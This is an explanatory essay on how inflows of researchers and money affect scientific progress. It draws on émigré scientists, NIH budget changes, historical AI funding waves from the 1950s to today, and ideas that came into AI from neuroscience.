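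The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore predicted the émigrés' fields from those in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been choosing subjects with an American career in mind. This raises the estimate to 71 per cent, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising areas. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish.

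Even the lower figure seems too large to be the work of 26 people. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500, or more than 170 per émigré, although some patents count in more than one class. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were only the most visible part of a larger movement. At least 34 younger chemists also came, and by 1944 the United States had taken in more than 133,000 German Jewish refugees. This wider inflow probably accounts for some of the increase. Some may also be growth that would have happened without any refugees, since the estimates become much less precise when each class is allowed its own trend. There is good evidence that the émigrés increased invention, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

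Inventors' patent histories show that the extra patents came from people entering the émigré classes. About 58 more inventors a year entered each class than the comparison would suggest, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans who had been active before 1933 did not become more productive. The 47 people who shared patents with the émigrés together had 8 patents in these classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

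The effect built up slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, about twenty years after the dismissals. Anyone who had measured it in 1938 would have found very little.

Moser and colleagues summarise earlier work by Waldinger, which found that output fell sharply and stayed low in the German departments that lost these scientists. Colleagues who remained did not become less productive, but doctoral students did worse and the departments hired weaker replacements. In both countries, the scientists seem to have mattered more to the next generation than to their established colleagues.

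### Why the two cases came out differently

Neither study found that established researchers gained measurably when outstanding foreigners arrived in their own subject. The studies' results differ on whether anyone else gained.

Part of the explanation is that chemistry had more room to grow than mathematics. A chemical company that expected to profit from an émigré's field could hire more chemists for it, and the Patent Office does not limit how many patents it grants in a year. A mathematics department could usually hire only when someone left. The émigré chemists could therefore draw new people into their subjects, while the émigré mathematicians mostly competed for existing positions.

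The studies also count different people. The totals for American mathematics include the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, but not mathematicians who started later. The chemists had most of their effect through such newcomers. Borjas and Doran examined students separately. Those with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but made up only about 3 per cent of students. Students of Americans who worked on Soviet-style subjects published less, and the average for all students fell slightly. Counting the new generation would therefore probably not have shown a large gain from the émigrés' arrival, although the figures are hard to interpret because good students tend to find good advisers.

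In the growth model, newcomers keep their head start only if they attract followers as fast as everyone else does. The chemists' fields attracted new inventors faster than similar fields did. If AI is like chemistry, the people a newcomer attracts could matter more than the newcomer's own work.

AI's funding is closer to that of chemistry, because companies employ most AI researchers and can expand whole teams around a promising idea. People can also learn to do useful AI research faster than the chemists' influence spread, so followers might start contributing within a few years instead of twenty. But they may be harder to equip than a chemist was in 1940, because they could need a share of a data centre rather than a laboratory bench.

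### Outsiders who arrive after a star dies

Newcomers may also hesitate to enter a field whose leaders are firmly established. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happens when one of those leaders dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used software that groups medical papers by content to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had recently published, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

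After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the star's subfield and other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6 per cent on average. Much of the increase came from newcomers to the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

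Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists use their influence over grants and journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Where the star's collaborators controlled funding or publication, fewer outsiders came in even after the star had died.

This is encouraging evidence about what outsiders can contribute, but it does not show that science as a whole moved faster, because a comparison between subfields leaves out what the newcomers' old fields lost. Similarly, when a neuroscientist moves into AI, AI gains more than science as a whole does.

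Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with very different kinds of teams, such as pure mathematics, where people work in tiny groups, or particle physics, where expensive equipment requires enormous ones. AI partly resembles both, because a theorist with a new idea about learning can work alone, but testing it on the largest models takes equipment that few organisations own. Lack of access to compute may keep more outsiders out of AI than the reputation of its leaders does.

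### What it costs to change subject

Researchers who move to a new subject leave some of their expertise behind. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and co-authors scored papers and patents by how far each departed from its author's previous work. They found that impact declines as the distance grows, and they call this decline the *pivot penalty*. It also appears when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic draw people into new subjects, so researchers leaving work that is going badly can't fully explain it.

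An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the paper's data and the breadth of its method but raised other possible explanations for the pivot penalty. For example, the rewards for changing direction may come late, and journals' preferences change over time. The reviewer also thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. These could be considerable for a whole field, because a newcomer's first few papers may be weak but still introduce a method that others later use well.

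The pivot penalty and the finding that outsiders write highly cited papers after a star's death can both be true. The penalty is an average over everyone who moves, including people with no particular advantage in their new subject, while those outsiders had chosen to enter a subfield where an opportunity had just opened up. Together, the findings suggest that a few well-placed newcomers help a field more than a general influx does.

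The penalty also delays the benefit of an inflow. If the newcomers in the earlier example of a 20 per cent inflow do only half as much useful work as the people already there, progress speeds up by 7 per cent at first instead of 15. The rest of the benefit comes only once they have learned the subject.

The penalty could be smaller for AI than the distance between subjects suggests. A statistician or physicist who moves into AI can keep using probability theory and much of the same mathematics, while an expert on a particular organism or instrument can reuse less of what they know. AI also changes quickly, so newcomers have fewer years of past work to learn than in a field where researchers still use forty-year-old results every day.

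Many scientists are reluctant to switch topics, and paying them to do so is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied grants for work on particular topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Scientists should need more money to apply when a topic is further from their existing work, so Myers compared who applied for which grants to estimate how much money it takes to get them to switch.

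Even a small change in what a scientist works on is expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost of shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread within a group) at four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes this shift as "a qualitatively small difference". These figures imply that the usual funding was about $330,000 a year. In the published version, however, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost.

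Paying scientists to move from medicine to AI may be easier than one would expect from the cost of this small change within medicine. A scientist who applies for a grant does a lot of work for an uncertain reward, most of which goes on research expenses, whereas an AI company can offer a definite job and a much higher salary. The best-paid AI researchers receive sums of this order as personal income. Some people also move because AI interests or worries them, and they need little persuading. They are likely to come first, which would make each further increase in the number of recruits more expensive than the last.

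### Research money and scientists' pay

When research funding increases, a significant part of the money goes to higher pay, according to Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). This happens because most research and development spending is on salaries, and the number of qualified people rises only slightly when pay rises.

Using US survey data, Goolsbee found that government spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Studies that treat all the extra spending as extra research may therefore overstate its effectiveness by 30 to 50 per cent. If the estimated increase in research were 10 per cent, the true increase would be between 6.7 and 7.7 per cent.

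When government funding raises researchers' wages, companies that receive none of it have to pay more too, so they can afford less research. A public programme can therefore reduce private invention while appearing to add to the total. Similarly, when AI companies raise more money, university departments and small firms could have to match the new salaries or lose people. Counting the companies' new staff would then exaggerate how much AI research had grown.

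Much of the money in AI goes on chips, unlike in the research Goolsbee studied, so higher salaries absorb a smaller part of a budget increase. Chips can also become more expensive when demand rises, however. Recruits from neighbouring fields should also limit the rise in pay, at least for ordinary research jobs, though there is less reason to expect this for the few people who have already trained the largest models.

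### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, or about 15 per cent growth a year. Medical schools expanded and hired many young researchers, often on salaries that depended on winning grants. After 2003, they had to compete for money that was no longer increasing.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used this episode to judge a proposal to double the budgets of other research agencies. According to SSTI, an organisation that follows US science policy, they argued that rapid increases do much less good than steady long-term growth. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argued that the doubling "did not appear to produce a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research" and made some existing problems worse, particularly for younger scientists.

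Multi-year grants help explain how a budget that nobody cut could cause a crisis. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, so that a quarter of the money becomes free for new grants each year. Its budget then grows by 15 per cent a year for five years and stays level afterwards. The agency has $66 million for new grants in the fifth year but only $42 million in the sixth, because it is still paying for grants it made during the boom. Money for new grants has fallen by 36 per cent just when the number of applicants is highest.

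Laboratories cut back quickly when funding is interrupted. Tham (2020) found that laboratories whose NIH grant renewals were delayed cut their spending by more than 20 per cent in an average month over the two years around the delay, and by over 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, though scientists with other grants could avoid part of it. A research group can therefore lose people within a few months who took years to train.

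The doubling is weaker evidence than the two migrations. It has no control group, so nobody knows what medical research would have looked like without the extra money. Five years may also be too short to judge. Freeman and Van Reenen stress that investments in knowledge and people take far longer than a federal funding cycle to produce results, and the émigré chemists had their greatest effect after two decades.

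Money can produce results faster in AI, where many experiments take days or weeks and do not require waiting for patients to recover or animals to age. If funding fell, companies would still have the chips they had bought, but their staff would be as exposed as young biologists were in 2003. They would perhaps be more exposed, since private investors can change their minds without waiting for the next annual budget.

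## Waves of AI funding from the 1950s to today

Funding for AI has risen and fallen several times. Periods when funding and interest fell sharply are called *AI winters*. Funders were usually reacting to how well the research was going, so the lessons people often draw from this history, that cuts set AI back and that large budgets push it forward, need testing.

To compare the waves, the older sums need converting to today's money. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices, because there is no price index for the particular things AI money buys. The figures in 2025 dollars below use the same method. They show what else people could have bought with the money, but they are a poor guide to how much computing it bought, since computers have become so much cheaper.

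### Military money in the 1950s and 1960s

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 (about $90,000 in 2025 dollars) towards the 1956 Dartmouth conference, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. The US military was already funding the field. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, the Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a card-punching machine, all provided by a military-funded laboratory.

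IBM staff helped to organise the Dartmouth conference, and the company might have become the field's main sponsor, but around 1960 an internal report advised it against broad support for AI. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, took on that role in 1962 and paid for most American AI research over the next three decades. At MIT, Project MAC, a programme on sharing one computer among many users, had an annual budget of $2.3 million. About a third of it went to AI, equivalent to about $8 million a year in 2025 dollars.

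J.C.R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office, justified the spending as a way to improve military command systems. In practice, researchers could work on almost anything, from proving theorems to understanding English. The money built up large research centres at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and their graduate programmes grew quickly. It also funded tools used far beyond AI. For example, McCarthy's programming language LISP needed automatic memory management, which was later adopted in languages such as Java.

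In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use. DARPA also gave AI its own budget line, which brought more scrutiny and more demands for interim reports. Researchers lost some of their freedom to choose problems. Accounts of the first AI winter often include this episode, but the National Research Council found that funding for the three main universities hardly fell.

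### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Translation by computer was a separate field with its own sponsors. From the mid-1950s the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation paid for research on it, mainly because they wanted to read Russian documents. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies on what they were getting for their money.

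ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put total spending on machine translation at $19.8 million, or about $210 million in 2025 dollars, and found no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future. The Air Force was paying $36 per thousand Russian words for machine translations that people then corrected, while contract translators charged $33. Another government service charged $16 per thousand English words, and science editors generally ranked its translations higher. When ALPAC asked translators to correct a machine's output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six found it about the same.

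ALPAC also printed sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration beside the output of four systems from the 1960s, and the older sentences read better. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls the comparison unfair because the 1954 program only had to handle a small set of sentences chosen in advance, while the later systems worked on scientific articles they had not been prepared for. But the comparison shows how a demonstration can mislead a funder, since translating a few dozen selected sentences gives almost no information about how much work remains.

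Hutchins also doubts the total. Perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's money went on computer equipment, and other grants had little to do with translation, so actual spending on American translation research may have been $12 million to $13 million.

The ALPAC report recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science in its own right, despite its reputation as an attack on all language research. The committee's chairman suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the average of about $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation. The increase didn't happen, and according to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years.

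Some of the decline had begun earlier. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsors had been growing pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. The grants listed in ALPAC's report support this only in part, because the sponsors had not reached a common view before the report came out. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $0.6 million in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell again. The CIA's last grant ran out in 1963, but the National Science Foundation's new grants rose from roughly $0.4 million in 1960 to $1.5 million in 1964.

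Projects at the University of Washington, the University of Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964, and the largest, at Georgetown University, had received no funding since 1963. After the report, work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Researchers in Europe and Japan also continued their work. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins describes a revival in the 1980s, with new methods and the first large operational systems.

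The cut clearly damaged American machine translation, but it is much less certain whether it delayed good machine translation anywhere. The systems of the 1960s relied on dictionaries and grammatical rules written by hand. The methods that eventually replaced them learn from millions of translated sentences, and in 1966 researchers had neither enough electronic text nor the computers to process it. Another ten years of funding would probably have produced longer lists of rules. It might also have kept more people in the field who could have tried something else, though there is no way to know what they would have found.

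### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The Edinburgh group also wanted an expensive American computer, the kind most US researchers used. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid dynamics, for an independent opinion. The council published his opinion with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

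Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. The first was advanced automation, such as machines that recognise printed letters. The second was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though often less than people had hoped. The third was work on general-purpose robots and similar projects, which was meant to connect the other two and make AI a single subject. Lighthill thought this work had been the most disappointing and saw little reason to pay for it.

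One reason was what Lighthill called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program searching for a proof has ten choices at every step. A proof of ten steps is then one of ten billion possible sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, so faster hardware alone won't solve the problem. This was a good objection to the search methods of the day, though it did not rule out better ways to decide which choices to try.

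Lighthill also argued that automation belonged with computer science and engineering, and that models of the brain belonged with biology and psychology. A funder who accepted this would send people and money from AI back to the fields they had come from.

The report's independence is open to question. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows from archives that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council was worried about costs. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* points out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill charged £491.40 for the survey, which took 39 working days.

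British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The size of the funding cut is hard to establish, because the council paid for AI out of its computer science budget. Research continued on a smaller scale, and in 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". But a review that autumn, which Agar also describes, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, suggesting that the group was short of both.

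The report had consequences in the United States too. The Pentagon appointed its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics and into projects with a definite military purpose. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the well-known mobile robot Shakey, more than it hurt centres that worked on other things.

### The national programmes of the 1980s

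Governments returned to AI in the early 1980s with much larger budgets. Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that used many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The project cost around ¥55 billion over a decade. Its engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialised ones.

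Britain replied in 1983 with the Alvey programme, on which government and industry planned to spend about £350 million over five years. Most of the money was for computing in general, including microchips and software. One part paid for "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a new name for much of the work that had gone out of favour after the Lighthill report.

The United States announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, and DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years, about $3.2 billion in 2025 dollars. The money was for better chips, faster computers and AI software, and for three military products: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. The National Research Council reports that federal funding for AI, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, or about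 27 per cent a year, nearly twice as fast as the NIH budget grew during its doubling.

Private investors followed, and many bought into companies that sold *expert systems*, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with experts. Others backed makers of expensive computers built specially to run LISP.

The programme's contractors had trouble meeting its most prominent milestones, partly because the goals depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. The Apollo programme was mostly engineering based on established science, so more engineers and more money could bring the Moon landing closer. But for a vehicle to drive itself over open country, a computer had to recognise rocks, ditches and shadows, and in 1983 nobody knew how to make one do that reliably, even with a deadline and a large budget.

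Expert systems could save companies money on narrow tasks, but McCarthy called them brittle because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make a system useless. Each new subject also needed a new set of rules, so a company that doubled its spending got about twice as many rules and no general improvement.

The LISP machines failed for the same reason as Japan's machines. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so fast that they destroyed the market for specialised ones. DARPA and the investors who bought specialised hardware lost their bet that it would stay ahead long enough to pay back its cost.

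Finally, much of the money went to organisations that were not primarily AI laboratories. Industry received about 60 per cent of the programme's funds, and more than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Their engineers were new to AI, much like scientists who change subject. The programme also funded graduate students, but a student who started a doctorate in 1984 could contribute little to a milestone in 1987.

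By the end of the decade, government interest in high-performance computing had moved from AI to problems such as weather modelling. The DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of about 45 per cent after inflation. Yet AI kept spreading under other names as companies built it into larger products, such as the office assistant in Microsoft's software. The number of AI-related US patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of that rise.

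### Shared tests and the return of speech and translation

Speech recognition did much better than the rest of the Strategic Computing Program. DARPA had funded it before, in 1971, when Lawrence Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a system that knew 10,000 words and understood any speaker. An advisory board reduced this to 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers.

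At the end of the five years, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came close to meeting the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, so researchers and officials disagreed over whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended it without the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned.

When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed beforehand on how to measure success. Every year each team ran its system on the same recordings, and the government's standards bureau helped to run the evaluation. A common score for such a test is the word error rate,

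(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the speaker actually said. If a system makes 60 substitutions, 20 omissions and 20 additions in a passage of 1,000 words, its error rate is 10 per cent.

This arrangement favoured statistical methods, which learn from recordings how likely particular sounds and word sequences are. Designers can adjust the thousands of numbers in such a system, rerun the test and keep the changes that lower the error rate. More recordings usually help too. A linguist who writes rules by hand can also use the score, but correcting one rule often upsets others, and no one can write rules as fast as a computer can adjust numbers. The score also didn't depend on the elegance of the underlying theory of language, so a small team with a good statistical model could show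 that its system was better than a famous laboratory's.

Good methods spread quickly, since everyone could see who had won and how. Teams from AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part without being DARPA contractors, so the programme drew in effort that its budget did not pay for. According to the National Research Council, the programme may also have narrowed the range of approaches. A team that must report a score every year will be tempted to drop a new method that needs five years to match the leaders.

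Translation was harder to score, because one sentence can have many good translations. ALPAC had already asked for practical ways to evaluate translations, and its own experiment in rating them influenced later tests. By the early 1990s, DARPA was funding machine translation again. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced BLEU, which scores a translation automatically by counting the short word sequences it shares with human translations. Developers could now test a change in minutes instead of waiting for human judges, which gave statistical translation the advantage that statistical speech recognition already had.

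Speech recognition is also a useful case for judging how much a funding gap slows progress. DARPA's gap lasted about eight years, but industrial groups, including one at IBM, continued the work. James and Janet Baker, whose statistical system at Carnegie Mellon was the forerunner of HARPY, were among the researchers who moved to IBM in 1975. Their program there needed about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. If the sentence took five seconds to say, the program was about 700 times too slow for real-time use. Computers that double in speed every two years would take about 19 years to become that much faster. The Bakers' own company began selling a program for continuous dictation on ordinary computers in 1997, roughly on that schedule.

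The match is partly luck, since the methods also improved and the later program recognized 23 times as many words. But it suggests that the price of computing affected when people could buy a dictation program more than the lack of DARPA funding did, because paying for more researchers in 1976 could not have made the computers of 1980 much faster.

### The private wave since 2012

Companies and investors have paid for most of the current wave. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, eight times as much as in 2012. The National Science Foundation's budget category that includes AI received about $195 million in 2016, after growing by only 9 per cent a year over two decades. Our World in Data reports that corporate investment in AI, adjusted for inflation, grew about 30-fold from 2013 to 2021, or about 53 per cent a year.

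In 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI, with $650 billion expected for 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). Much of this pays for data centres and other physical infrastructure, but some pays for people. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A hundred such packages would cost $6.25 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of what the four companies spent in 2025.

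In this wave, unlike those of the 1980s, the technical advance came before most of the money. The image-recognition network AlexNet appeared in 2012, when private investment was still small. Investors then had a method that kept improving with more data and computing power, so they could buy progress in a way that the sponsors of expert systems could not. They also bet on chips with a large market outside AI, since the graphics processors that trained the early networks had been developed for video games. The wave has not ended, so nobody yet knows how its profits or the duration of its funding will compare with those of earlier waves.

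### The waves compared

The table gives yearly spending in 2025 dollars and as a share of the paying country's GDP. The last three rows cover spending around the world, so their shares use United States GDP and are only meant to give a sense of scale.

| Wave | Who paid | Spending a year | Share of GDP | Salaries and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Project MAC, mid-1960s | US Defense Department | $8 million | 0.0001% | Split unknown |
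| US machine translation, 1956–65 | Defense Department, National Science Foundation, CIA | $21 million | 0.0003% | Up to a third on machines |
| Speech understanding, 1971–76 | DARPA | $21 million | 0.0002% | Split unknown |
| British AI before the Lighthill report | Science Research Council | No separate figure | Unknown | Split unknown |
| Fifth Generation, from 1982 | Japanese government | Roughly $90 million | 0.001% | Split unknown; the aim was new machines |
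| Alvey programme, from 1983 | British government and industry | Roughly $300 million, mostly not for AI | 0.02% | Split unknown |
| All US federal AI research, 1988 | Mainly DARPA | $750 million | 0.005% | Split unknown |
| AI start-ups, 2016 | Private investors | $6.7 billion | 0.03% | Split unknown |
| Four largest technology firms, 2025 | The firms themselves | $380 billion | 1.2% | Largely machines and buildings |
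| The same four firms, 2026 (expected) | The firms themselves | About $630 billion | 2% | Largely machines and buildings |

At their 2025 rate, the four companies spent as much in five hours as the US government spent on machine translation in ten years. Their spending for the year was about 500 times what the federal government spent on all AI research in 1988. These comparisons exaggerate the growth of research because the companies also use their data centres to serve customers, while the older figures are nearly all for research and development.

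The cuts in the earlier waves also look less dramatic in dollar terms. The machine translation budget whose loss supposedly caused an AI winter would not cover the pay of one of today's highest-paid researchers. With budgets that small, two or three officials could end most of a country's research on a subject, and one company or foreign government could keep it going.

### Did cuts slow progress, and did money speed it up?

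Funding cuts slowed American machine translation, British robotics and the robotics group at the Stanford Research Institute, all of which lost people. But in each case related work went on with another funder, in another country or under another name. Computational linguistics continued after the ALPAC report, and IBM kept working on speech recognition after DARPA stopped funding it. The AI winters are barely visible in long-run measures of AI's progress, which also suggests that the cuts did limited damage to the field as a whole.

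The cuts that followed the ALPAC and Lighthill reports may have fallen on methods that were not working. Funders are more likely to withdraw from a subject that is stuck, so the years after a cut would often have been slow anyway. If so, slow progress after these reports is weak evidence that the cuts did harm. The cuts also don't show that it would be harmless to stop funding a method that is improving rapidly, because AI's history has no example of that.

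The 1980s are good evidence that money alone does not speed up progress. Federal funding more than doubled in real terms in four years, but the best-known projects still missed their targets. Speech recognition, funded by the same agency in the same years, improved steadily. It had a statistical method that got better with more data and computing, a performance measure everyone accepted, and companies ready to turn the results into products. The vehicle and pilot's assistant projects had less of all three. Speech may also have been an easier problem, so this comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

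It is also hard to draw general lessons from these waves. The boom of the 1980s disappointed its sponsors, while the boom since 2012 has produced rapid progress. The second had better methods, far cheaper computing, text and pictures from the internet, private instead of public sponsors, and hundreds of times as much money. With only two cases, it is impossible to tell how much each of these five differences mattered. A few cases are enough to refute a universal claim. The 1980s show that a large budget is not sufficient, and speech recognition shows that a subject can survive the loss of its main sponsor. But a few cases can't show how much faster AI would progress if its funding rose by 20 per cent.

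### Government money in AI patents

*The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects of government funding* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) examined 114,670 US AI patents from 1976 to 2019. Government agencies owned 929 of them, with the Navy holding the most. Another 3,597 acknowledged government support, which came from the Defense Department in nearly half of cases.

Iori and colleagues examined whether later inventors built on these patents more than on others. Each patent cites earlier ones, so the citations form chains from the oldest patents to the newest. The researchers counted how many chains pass through each patent. If three chains lead from the earliest patents to a given patent and four lead from it to the most recent ones, it lies on 3 × 4 = 12 chains. A patent can lie on many chains even if few others cite it directly, as long as those few became important.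 Two patents on statistical speech recognition, from Bell Laboratories and IBM, each received fewer than 200 direct citations in thirty years but lie on the main route through the citation network.

Patents with government support scored 224 per cent higher on average than others of the same kind and position in the network. Patents that agencies owned scored 868 per cent higher. The advantage was greatest for early inventions and shrank by about 6 per cent with each step along the chains. At that rate it disappears after about 31 steps. This fits the history of DARPA, which supported AI when few companies would and mattered less as private money arrived.

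Government agencies may simply have been good at picking subjects that were about to become important. As one of two checks for this, Iori and colleagues compared each government-backed patent with a similar one from the same technical area and stage of development, which made the estimated effect larger. But two patents in the same area can still differ in how promising they looked to an official at the time.

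The study's second method used changes in military research as a natural experiment, on the reasoning that the Pentagon's budget depends on world politics, not the prospects of AI. This gave a coefficient of 45.9 on a logarithmic scale. Taken literally, this estimate means that government support would multiply the number of chains through a patent by about 9 × 10^19, which is more than the number of chains in the entire network (3.2 × 10^19). This impossible result suggests that military research is linked to a patent's position in some other way, for instance because the Pentagon is active in technical areas that were already central. This part of the study therefore adds little to the simpler comparisons.

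The result also depends heavily on the choice of measure. When Iori and colleagues counted ordinary citations, government-backed patents generally did worse than others. They argue that citation counts miss an invention's long-term influence, and the two speech patents are a good example. Still, a result that reverses when the measure changes needs confirmation from other data, especially since many of the most important ideas in AI were published in papers and never patented.

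Even if the estimates are right, they measure the direction of research, not its speed. If the Navy pays for early work on speech recognition, later inventors may build on that work instead of something else, and AI as a whole may progress no faster.

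## What came into AI from neuroscience, statistics and physics

Many of the methods behind modern AI began in other disciplines, but they sped the field up only if AI researchers would otherwise have found them later or not at all. One way to judge this is to check whether anyone reached the same idea without help from the neighbouring field, and how much earlier or later they did so. How an idea arrived also matters, because a scientist who changes jobs, an engineer who reads a biology paper and a funder from outside AI are different kinds of inflow.

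### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the two main types they found. A simple cell responds to a light or dark bar at one place and one angle. A complex cell also responds to a bar at one angle, but the bar can be in any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably combines the signals of several simple cells.

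In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, developed the Neocognitron, a program that alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. Later layers responded to larger and more complicated shapes. Fukushima could take the findings about these cells from published papers, so the idea reached AI without a neuroscientist having to move into the field.

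*Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) distinguishes the biologists' contribution from Fukushima's. Hubel and Wiesel had already proposed a hierarchy of cells that each respond to a small part of the picture and pool their signals. Fukushima introduced *weight sharing*, in which a group of units detects the same feature in different places using the same weights. For example, a detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels fits in 576 positions on a picture 28 pixels square. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights the program has to learn from 14,400 (25 for each position) to 25.

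Weight sharing, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, made convolutional networks practical. It departed from the biology, and nothing in the cat data suggested it. The simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel described in 1959 differed in shape, and the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that these areas get larger away from the centre of gaze.

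Engineers also had their own reason to invent weight sharing. In 1987 Alex Waibel built a speech recogniser that shared weights across time, because a "b" sounds much the same early or late in a recording. Someone would probably have done the same for pictures soon afterwards, even without the Neocognitron.

Fukushima's seven-year lead seems to have made little difference. Lindsay recounts that a small network of this kind, now called a *convolutional neural network*, could read handwritten digits in 1989, but that the design became popular only with AlexNet in 2012. For most of that time, researchers lacked large collections of labelled photographs and fast enough chips. If weight sharing had arrived in 1987 instead of 1980, AlexNet would probably have appeared at about the same time.

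### Animal learning and rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and learns from rewards which ones to repeat. One of its main methods, *temporal-difference learning*, corrects a prediction as soon as a later prediction disagrees with it, without waiting for the final outcome. In its simplest form the rule is

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)],

where V is the reward the program expects from a situation and α sets the size of each correction.

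Suppose an animal has learned that a light means food, so that V(light) is 1. An experimenter then plays a tone before the light and gives no food. With α at 0.1, the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.1, although no food has ever followed it. Real animals learn this way too, and psychologists call it second-order conditioning. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) describes temporal-difference methods as inseparable from research on such experiments.

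People, ideas and outside money all contributed to the method. Richard Sutton, who developed it with Andrew Barto, had a first degree in psychology. Their work began at the University of Massachusetts with a US Air Force-funded project to test a theory that individual neurons seek rewards.

But getting from the animal data to the algorithm also took mathematical work. Sutton and Barto published a model of conditioning in 1981 and a better one, based on temporal-difference learning, in 1990. Both models relied on largely the same experiments, but by 1990 Sutton and Barto had worked out the mathematical problem a learner faces when rewards come late.

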